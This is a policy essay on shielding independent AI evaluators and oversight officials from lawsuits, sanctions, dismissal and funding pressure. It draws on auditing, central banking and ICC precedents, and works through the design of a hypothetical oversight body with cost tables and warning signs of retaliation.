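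The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has won broader relief. Researchers founded it in 2022, after Meta demanded that two New York University academics abandon a study of disinformation on its service. In July 2026, the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the visa policy itself instead of only forbidding named officials to enforce it. The court did not decide the coalition's argument that the policy was unconstitutionally vague. In late November, the coalition was still waiting for a ruling on its request to clarify the order, according to the lawsuit's case page.

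Two legal groups, the Knight Institute and Protect Democracy, filed the case on the coalition's behalf, so it did not have to pay for a large legal team by itself. Even so, some of its foreign members had made plans to leave the United States before the judge ruled.

### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to punish people who test its models in good faith. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). The legal safe harbour would commit a developer not to sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. The technical safe harbour would commit it not to suspend their accounts. An independent party, such as a university, could vet applicants so that the developer could not admit only friendly researchers.

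Some developers offer outside evaluators partial protection. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to sue over good-faith security research, but that term traditionally means looking for flaws in software, and testing whether a model deceives its users may not qualify. Both companies have also paid outsiders to attack particular safeguards. OpenAI chose the participants in its 2025 contest on biological risks and made them sign non-disclosure agreements, which prevented them from publishing their findings. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, released a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt.

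Under a safe harbour, a criminal caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Vetting testers addresses most of this problem, as does requiring them to report dangerous results privately first. A more serious weakness is that a developer's promise binds only the developer, so prosecutors could still bring charges. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but a new attorney general could withdraw that policy. A safe harbour also doesn't give testers access to unreleased models.

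### Laws against abusive lawsuits

California law lets people who are sued over their speech on a public issue ask for early dismissal. The claimant must then show that the case has a real chance of success. A claimant who can't show this normally pays the defendant's legal fees. Breyer used this law to strike out X's state-law claims. The law does not apply to federal claims, which he had to dismiss on ordinary grounds, or to subpoenas, which are not claims.

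Protection against abusive suits depends on where the case is heard, and a developer can often choose the court in its contract. Since November 2024, X's terms have required disputes to be heard in courts in northern Texas, where federal judges do not apply the state's law against such suits. An evaluator should therefore read the clause on courts as carefully as the one on fees.

The EU adopted a directive against abusive lawsuits in April 2024 and gave member states until 7 May 2026 to write it into national law. Judges can dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, make the claimant put up money for the defendant's costs and impose penalties. If an American developer brings an abusive suit in the United States against a researcher who lives in the EU, the researcher can seek compensation in her home courts, and EU courts must refuse to enforce the American judgment. The directive covers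 only civil cases with a cross-border element, so a French evaluator sued by a French developer in Paris would depend on any protections France had added. It doesn't cover visa bans or prosecutions.

### Whistleblower laws and whom they leave out

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must produce strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside evaluator may do the same work without this protection. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

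The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive goes much further, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, and to some extent the organisations that employ them. It forbids reprisals such as cancelling a contract early and blacklisting someone across an industry, the two an evaluator has most reason to fear. However, it protects only reports of breaches of the law, and a finding that a model deceives its users might be alarming without revealing any breach.

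### What a contract can secure

Until legislators fill these gaps, an evaluator's best protection is probably its contract. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for developers to limit non-disclosure agreements. A developer could ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect things like security, privacy and trade secrets. The letter also says developers should protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering conclusions, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Many signatories run or work for evaluators, so they would benefit from these terms, but they also know which ones matter.

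OpenAI has described the confidentiality and publication rules it applies to outside testers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research allows OpenAI to ask for the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

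Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such terms "meta-transparency" rights, which let an evaluator publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. They are valuable because a developer can weaken a report without censoring it, for example by giving the evaluators an older version of the model or canceling interviews. Readers will blame the evaluators for a thin report unless they can say what happened.

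### What happens when a company dismisses its auditor

Financial auditors have the same problem as private evaluators, since the company they examine hires and pays them. When a company listed in the United States changes its auditor, it must report this to the securities regulator within four business days and disclose any serious disagreement with the auditor over its accounts in the previous two financial years. It must also publicly file a letter from the auditor saying whether the auditor agrees with that description. EU law is stricter and allows a company to dismiss its statutory auditor only on proper grounds, which exclude a difference of opinion about accounting. Both sides must explain the departure to the authorities.

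The same rule would suit AI evaluation. A developer that ended an evaluator's access would have to announce it within days and describe any dispute over methods or findings, and the evaluator could publish a reply. The two sides could put this in their contract, so no new law is necessary.

Evidence from auditing suggests that such a rule would have limited benefits. In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), Clive Lennox estimated what kind of report British companies would have received if they had made the opposite decision about changing auditors. They would have received critical reports more often, which suggests that they kept or replaced auditors to get more favourable reports. British law already gave departing auditors ways to warn shareholders. Disclosure makes a dismissal more embarrassing, but a company may accept brief embarrassment to avoid further critical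 findings. The rule also wouldn't cover a developer that lets an evaluator's contract expire and hires someone else, unless non-renewal counted as dismissal.

### Losing a client worth 40 percent of income

Suppose an evaluator earns and spends €5 million a year, €2 million of it from one developer, and has €1 million in reserve. It publishes a critical report, the developer leaves, and the evaluator needs ten months to replace the work. It now loses about €167,000 a month. All these figures are invented:

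| Arrangement | Monthly loss once the fees stop | How long the reserve lasts after the developer gives notice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | €167,000 | 6 months |
| Developer must pay for six months after giving notice | €167,000 | 12 months |
| A shared fund replaces half the lost fees | €83,000 | 12 months |
| No client provides more than 15 percent of income | €62,500 | 16 months |

Without protection, the evaluator would be about €670,000 short by the end of the ten months. If each employee costs €100,000 a year, that would pay for nearly seven people for a year, so staff who had nothing to do with the report could lose their jobs over it. Any of the other three arrangements would let the evaluator survive without cuts. None would be enough if other developers also avoided the evaluator, because the ten months could then become years.

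The director can do this calculation without being threatened. If she thinks a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, its expected cost to her organisation is €500,000 in fees over the ten months, whereas a milder summary costs nothing that year.

Studies of auditing have found mixed evidence of this effect. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) found that local offices of the big American accounting firms were no more lenient with clients who mattered more to the office's income, and if anything were stricter. *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China* (Chen, Sun and Wu, 2010) found that, up to 2000, individual auditors in China were less likely to criticise the accounts of clients who were important to them. That pattern disappeared after China strengthened investor protection.

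A plausible explanation is that auditors resist pressure when they could lose more from a bad audit than from losing a client. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and a valuable reputation, and investors may sue it. AI evaluators have few clients, and nobody has yet penalized one for missing a danger, so their position is probably closer to that of the Chinese auditors before the reforms.

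The international ethics code for accountants treats fees above 15 percent of a firm's income from one listed client as a threat to the firm's independence, and generally requires the firm to step down after five such years in a row. An AI evaluator could hardly obey that rule, because it would need at least seven clients paying equal fees and there are not many more frontier developers than that. Evaluators could do other work, such as testing models for banks or hospitals, but that might take their specialists away from the most dangerous systems.

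### Paying through a third party

If evaluators cannot spread their income over enough clients, someone else could collect the money and pay them. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment they ran with the state's regulator. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

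The auditors in that group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from central payment. An AI scheme should therefore copy the repeat measurements too. Random assignment would be harder to copy, since few organisations can test a model for risks such as dangerous knowledge of biology.

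Evaluators still mostly charge the companies they test. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price until the field develops a better arrangement. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, accepts no other grants or investments from developers it tests, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off evaluations of that developer. These rules make it hard for a developer to buy a particular finding, but the developer can still stop hiring Apollo.

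### Sharing the cost of lawyers

A small evaluator cannot afford to keep lawyers on retainer in case it is sued, but twenty sharing the cost probably can. Investigative journalists have tried this through Reporters Shield, which began in 2023. It charges news organisations a yearly fee and defends them against lawsuits meant to silence them. Security researchers have had a charitable legal defence fund since the same year, with initial money from Google.

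A fund for evaluators should not depend on one government or one developer. Reporters Shield started with support from the US foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025, and a developer that supports the fund could be the next opponent in court. The fund should cover subpoenas as well as lawsuits, since OpenAI subpoenaed Encode without suing it. Like the fund for officials, it would need a reserve for several cases at once.

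A fund also has to decide whom to defend. If it defended careless work, its costs would rise and developers could dismiss the whole field as reckless. It could require members to follow published testing standards and have other members review their methods before any dispute. These requirements would also protect members' reputations, although a large developer might try to influence the standards.

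### Would embedded evaluators be safer?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They would check that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine models during and after training. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately. Evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). A team from METR has since begun work there and will publish its risk assessments, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026).

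The proposal addresses a real weakness, since an evaluator who sees a model for a week before release cannot tell how the company trained it or what its staff already knew. Permanent access would also make exclusion more visible, because a developer would have to remove a team known to be there instead of quietly not inviting it back.

But embedding also makes the evaluators easier to pressure. The developer's staff would know them personally and see which files they open. They would learn trade secrets, which would give the developer more grounds to sue them after a dispute. They would also be obvious hires for the developer, so they would need a paid waiting period like the one suggested for departing regulators.

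Amodei compared the plan to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, found the comparison weak. A supervisor can order a bank to stop an activity or replace its managers, but Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. She said evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the developer picks them, limits what they see and may ignore them. Her remarks appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story.

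Even bank supervisors have not always been protected. Carmen Segarra worked inside Goldman Sachs as an examiner for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which dismissed her in May 2012 after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change her finding that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that it dismissed her over the finding. Her lawsuit failed because the law protected only employees who reported a possible breach of a law or regulation, and the courts held that her finding rested on guidance that was neither. Most AI safety standards are also voluntary, so a whistleblower law for embedded evaluators would need to cover findings that a company broke its own commitments, as well as findings that it broke the law.

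Funding is the other difficulty. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that will also supply evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic conceded that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also said pooled or government money would be better. Accenture already had a joint business with Anthropic that helps large companies use Anthropic's models. That seems hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum letter, which says evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

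OpenAI's version is narrower. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The short term also matters for retaliation, because Apollo may be negotiating an extension while it writes its conclusions, like a judge who needs her government to reappoint her.

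Critics also object to the companies running the scheme at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported wider doubts about evaluators' independence and the science of testing. A voluntary scheme can still produce useful findings, as METR's published work shows, but a developer can end it when the findings hurt its interests.

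*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A law could set the terms that the voluntary version leaves to the developer's goodwill. An independent body could choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers, and a developer could remove a team only for stated reasons that the evaluators could contest. Until such a law exists, embedded evaluators will know far more than outsiders about the company they assess, but will depend on it at least as much as outsiders do.

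## Combining the protections: a worked design

Suppose a mid-sized democracy is writing the law for a new AI oversight body with seven board members and sixty evaluators. The evaluators test models. The board publishes the results and can fine a developer or order a model off the market. Most of the developers the body supervises are American. The country's government usually obeys the courts, though a future one may not.

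### The design

Board members serve a single ten-year term, and the terms end at even intervals, so a government that lasts four years fills two or three of the seven seats. Fourteen-year terms like the Federal Reserve's would limit such a government to two seats, but expertise in AI goes out of date too quickly for terms that long. Ten years is a compromise, and its weakness is that a government that wins a second election fills five or six seats. If the government leaves a seat empty for six months, the legislature fills it, so the government cannot disable the board by blocking appointments, as the United States did to the WTO's Appellate Body. The members elect their own chair, who has one vote like everyone else.

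Only a court can remove a member, and only for incapacity or serious misconduct connected with the job. The law defines these grounds and the removal procedure. Much of Lisa Cook's case was about what "cause" means and what hearing she was owed, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) points out that Congress could still define both. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that without notice or court review, for-cause protection would be "little more than at-will employment" (Roll Call's *Supreme Court stops Trump firing of Fed board member* (2026)).

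The law also says that an accused member keeps working until the court rules, while a deputy takes over any file the accusation concerns. American judges have had to decide case by case whether an official stays in office during a lawsuit. The Supreme Court kept Gwynne Wilcox, a labour relations official, out of office during hers but let Shira Perlmutter, head of the copyright office, stay. Two further rules come from the EU's law on central bank governors. A suspension counts as a removal, and both the person and the institution can challenge it. The EU rule gives them two months to do so, according to *ECJ annuls a national measure against an independent central banker*.

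After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the United States probably could not copy this part of the design. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court left open whether officials outside "the heartland of executive power" could be protected from removal. But AI testing has no founding-era precedent to support a claim to that protection.

Four votes decide a case. The board publishes its reasons and any minority argument, but not how each member voted. Members' names are public because a developer must be able to object to a biased decision-maker. An independent ethics officer keeps evaluators' names in a sealed register.

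The law bars suits against individuals over good-faith acts but leaves the body itself liable. It requires the government to pay defence costs as the bills arrive, and an independent fund pays if the government doesn't. Both cover subpoenas and prosecutions as well as lawsuits. The design borrows its definition of legal protection from the International Association of Deposit Insurers (2010), which includes former staff and "lawfully delegated agents", so contracted evaluators get the same defence as employees, even after their contracts end. A contractor whose work stops early because of a finding is paid for the full term.

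An official may also want to sue, as three sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) have done. The fund may support one such case at a time, up to a fixed limit, because a long case with poor odds could use up the money others need for their defence.

Before anyone is sanctioned, staff open second accounts at local banks and the body moves its email and files to suppliers outside the United States. Each board member has a trained alternate who can vote in her place.

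### What the defence fund costs

If each of the 67 people has a 2 percent chance of being sued in any year, there would be an average of 67 × 0.02, or 1.34, suits a year. If each defence costs $400,000, the average cost would be $536,000 a year, or $8,000 per person.

A fund that holds only the average annual cost, $536,000 for 1.34 lawsuits, can pay for one suit but not two. If suits are independent, the chance of no suits in a year is 0.98⁶⁷, or 26 percent, and the chance of exactly one is 67 × 0.02 × 0.98⁶⁶, or 35 percent. That leaves a 39 percent chance of two or more, so the fund would run short in about two years out of five.

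A reserve of $1.2 million covers three suits, which is enough in 95 percent of years. Even if the body refilled it every January, though, the fund would have a 37 percent chance of running out at least once in ten years. With $2 million, the chance falls to about 2 percent. AI oversight is too new for anyone to estimate these inputs from experience, so a designer should see how the answer changes with them:

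| Assumption | Average yearly cost | Reserve for 95% of years | Reserve for 99% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance, $400,000 per suit | $536,000 | $1.2 million | $2.0 million |
| 1% chance | $268,000 | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| 5% chance | $1.34 million | $2.4 million | $3.2 million |
| $1 million per suit | $1.34 million | $3.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 20 contractors also covered | $696,000 | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
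| Every lawsuit names five people | $536,000 | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because a developer that dislikes a report can sue everyone who worked on it. The average cost is the same as in the first row, but the reserve needed to cover costs in 99 percent of years doubles. Defendants who share a lawyer would cost somewhat less. The invented body therefore starts with a $2 million reserve, adds the average cost each year and buys insurance for the next $2 million.

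Sanctions cut the ICC off from dollars, according to Quell (2026) in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, so the fund should hold its reserve in local currency at a local bank. Insurance could fail at the same time, since the Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) lists insurers among the European businesses that risk punishment for serving the court.

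### Four attacks on the design

In the first attack, the government dislikes a finding and tries to remove the chair. It has to bring evidence to a court, and she keeps her seat until the court rules. Even if the government succeeds, it gains only one vote. If each member has a 20 percent chance of giving in to a threat, a threat sways a majority of the seven-member board about 3 percent of the time, and about 10 percent once a government ally has replaced the chair. But if the government has already filled three other seats with allies, replacing her gives it a majority. It could also persuade the legislature to abolish the body, and no clause in an ordinary law can prevent that.

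The court must still be able to act against a corrupt chair. Even when the EU's judges annulled the suspension of Latvia's central bank governor, they accepted that a suspension may be necessary to stop someone from obstructing an investigation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019). The invented country's court can suspend the chair for the same reason if the prosecutor brings enough evidence.

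In the second attack, a foreign state sanctions three board members after an order against one of its companies. Because the votes are secret, the state cannot tell who supported the order, but it can sanction the three best-known members anyway. They keep their seats and their pay, but the serious danger is that they resign. If they did and the law still required four votes, any one of the four remaining members could block a decision by giving in, and there is a 59 percent chance that at least one would. With alternates in the empty seats, the chance of a blocked decision returns to about 3 percent, provided that the sanctions have not frightened the others.

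The design can compensate the three for lost cards and cancelled trips, but it cannot restore a visa. It also should not rely on a blocking statute. On 4 December 2026, the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, still gave no clear answer on whether the EU would use its blocking statute to protect the ICC. He pointed to diplomacy and to a recent notice meant to help European companies keep serving the court, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. If the United States sanctioned the whole body, American developers could no longer give it their models, and most of its testing would stop. A partner institute abroad could continue some of the work, but the design does not solve this problem.

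In the third attack, a company sues two evaluators by name. Their defence costs $800,000, which leaves enough in the reserve for three more suits. A local court substitutes the body as defendant, and the evaluators keep working on the file. The company may argue that people it is suing cannot judge it fairly. If the law accepted that argument, any developer could remove an evaluator by suing her, so a developer's suit filed after testing begins is not a ground for replacing anyone.

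However, the evaluators' names are now in court records. In February 2026, a public court website showed the names of some Northern Irish police officers who were seeking compensation for a data leak (Gould, 2026, *PSNI*). The body's lawyers should ask for anonymity in their first filing. If the company sues in California, the court there would not have to apply the country's immunity law, and the two evaluators would depend on the fund.

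The leak for which those officers wanted compensation is a good model for the fourth attack, a leaked staff list. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered an information request with a spreadsheet whose hidden data gave the surnames, initials, ranks and roles of all 9,483 officers and staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *£750,000 fine for PSNI over data breach* (2024). Dissident republicans later obtained the list, and some officers moved house or installed home security (The Irish Times' *PSNI officers and staff affected by data breach offered £7,500 compensation each* (2026)). Britain's data protection regulator found that simple procedures could have prevented the leak.

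Northern Ireland's government set aside £119 million for the costs of the PSNI data breach (Northern Ireland Department of Justice, *Statement*, 2025). By May 2026, more than 5,000 people had received £7,500 each, and several hundred claims were still open (Police Professional, *More than £40m paid to officers and staff over PSNI data breach*, 2026). The £119 million is about £12,500 per person. At that rate, a similar leak at the invented body would cost roughly £840,000. The body needs a separate budget for this, or one leak could use up much of its defence fund.

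The damage is limited because the staff list leaves out home addresses and does not show who worked on which report. Only the sealed register records that. But a foreign state could still ban all sixty evaluators, and compensation would not lift the ban.

### Who controls each protection

The attacks suggest a simple check, which is to ask who could switch a protection off:

| Protection | Own government | Foreign state | Regulated firm | Hostile individuals |
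|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single term, removal by a court | Holds while it obeys the courts | Keeps her in post, but not her bank account | Holds | No effect |
| Secret majority vote | Fails once its allies hold four seats | Partial: it can punish all seven | Mostly holds | Partial |
| Withheld names | Fails: the employer has the list | Holds until a leak or subpoena | Weak: the firm has met the testers | Holds until a leak |
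| Immunity from suit | Partial: it can repeal the law | Fails in that state's courts | Holds in local courts | Stops lawsuits, not threats |
| Government indemnity | Fails: it controls the money | Pays for some losses | Holds | Pays for lawyers |
| Independent fund | Holds if it cannot replace the trustees | Fails if the money is in that state's banks | Holds unless the firm finances it | Pays for lawyers |
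| Local banks and software | Fails if it can pressure the suppliers | Partial | Fails if the firm is the supplier | No effect |

A protection fails if the retaliator controls it. This applies to companies as well as governments, since several AI developers also sell email and cloud storage. An oversight body that keeps its files with a company it supervises gives that company a way to read its work or cut off access to it. For each potential retaliator, the designer should look for at least two protections that someone else controls.

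### Where the protections conflict

Hiding evaluators' names makes it harder to check them for bias. The sealed register solves much of this problem but puts the most sensitive information in one place. Secrecy can also spread from names to other information. In 2026 a non-profit watchdog sued for information about what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier AI models in the United States (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). Hale (2026) reported the suspicion that the secrecy could hide corruption (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The invented body should therefore publish its methods and standards, withholding only names and dangerous technical details.

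Secret votes conflict with reasoned dissent, because readers can sometimes guess who wrote the dissent. Naurin argues in *The dilemma of dissent* that courts find it harder to get the public to comply when their judges disagree publicly, which is a reason to hide disagreement even where nobody fears retaliation. But people read a safety report to learn how dangerous a model is, and the reviewers' doubts are part of the evidence. The design therefore publishes the minority's argument and accepts the risk that its author will be identified.

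Members may not reveal their votes, even to sign a dissent, while anyone who took part in the vote is still in office. If six of the seven members revealed their votes, they would expose the seventh. If members were free to disclose their votes, a government could also demand that they do so as proof of loyalty. The drawback is that an honest member can't defend herself in public.

Preparing for sanctions also makes leaks more likely, because alternates and partner institutes need copies of the files. Partners should get the test logs without the names of the people who ran the tests.

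### Keeping protected officials accountable

Every order states the published standard of danger, the test results and why the board thinks the results meet the standard. The developer can challenge the order in court and get a first ruling within ten days, while the order stays in force.

Outside reviewers check both the AI body's accounts and its evaluations. *External Audit Arrangements at Central Banks* (Arda, Gororo et al., 2018) reviews how central banks have their annual accounts audited and keep the auditors independent. The AI body's accounts need the same independent audit, but a financial audit doesn't check whether its evaluators are competent. The national audit office therefore picks one in ten evaluations at random each year and pays outside testers to repeat them.

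The court can remove a member for misconduct without waiting for a criminal verdict, but only on full proof. A suspension requires only sufficient indications of serious misconduct, as in the Latvian case. Waiting for full proof could leave a corrupt member in the job for some months, though not in charge of the cases in question.

### Signs that retaliation is working

Intimidation rarely leaves direct evidence, and each of its usual symptoms has an innocent explanation:

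| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators resign after an unwelcome finding | Industry pays better | Whether those who left had worked on the same file |
| More members step aside from cases | Experts often have real conflicts of interest | Whether the declared interests support each withdrawal |
| Cases against one country's companies stall | Those cases are harder | How long similar cases against other companies took |
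| Reports become milder between drafts | Reviewers corrected exaggerations | Whether the test results changed or only the wording |
| Outside partners stop helping | Their funding or interests changed | Whether they would help if nobody named them |

The last of these signs may appear before the others, because outsiders have less protection than staff. The Coalition for the ICC told the European Commission that fear of American retaliation was already threatening groups' ability to file briefs, provide evidence and attend meetings at the court.

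Counting departures helps separate a pattern from chance. If one evaluator in ten normally leaves each year, six of the sixty will leave in an average year, and eleven or more will leave in only about 3 percent of years. Eleven or more departures in a year should trigger an outside review, with confidential interviews of those who left. The audit office should also count departures by speciality. If the body's only two experts on biological weapons resign, the yearly total may look normal even though nobody is left to run the biological weapons tests.
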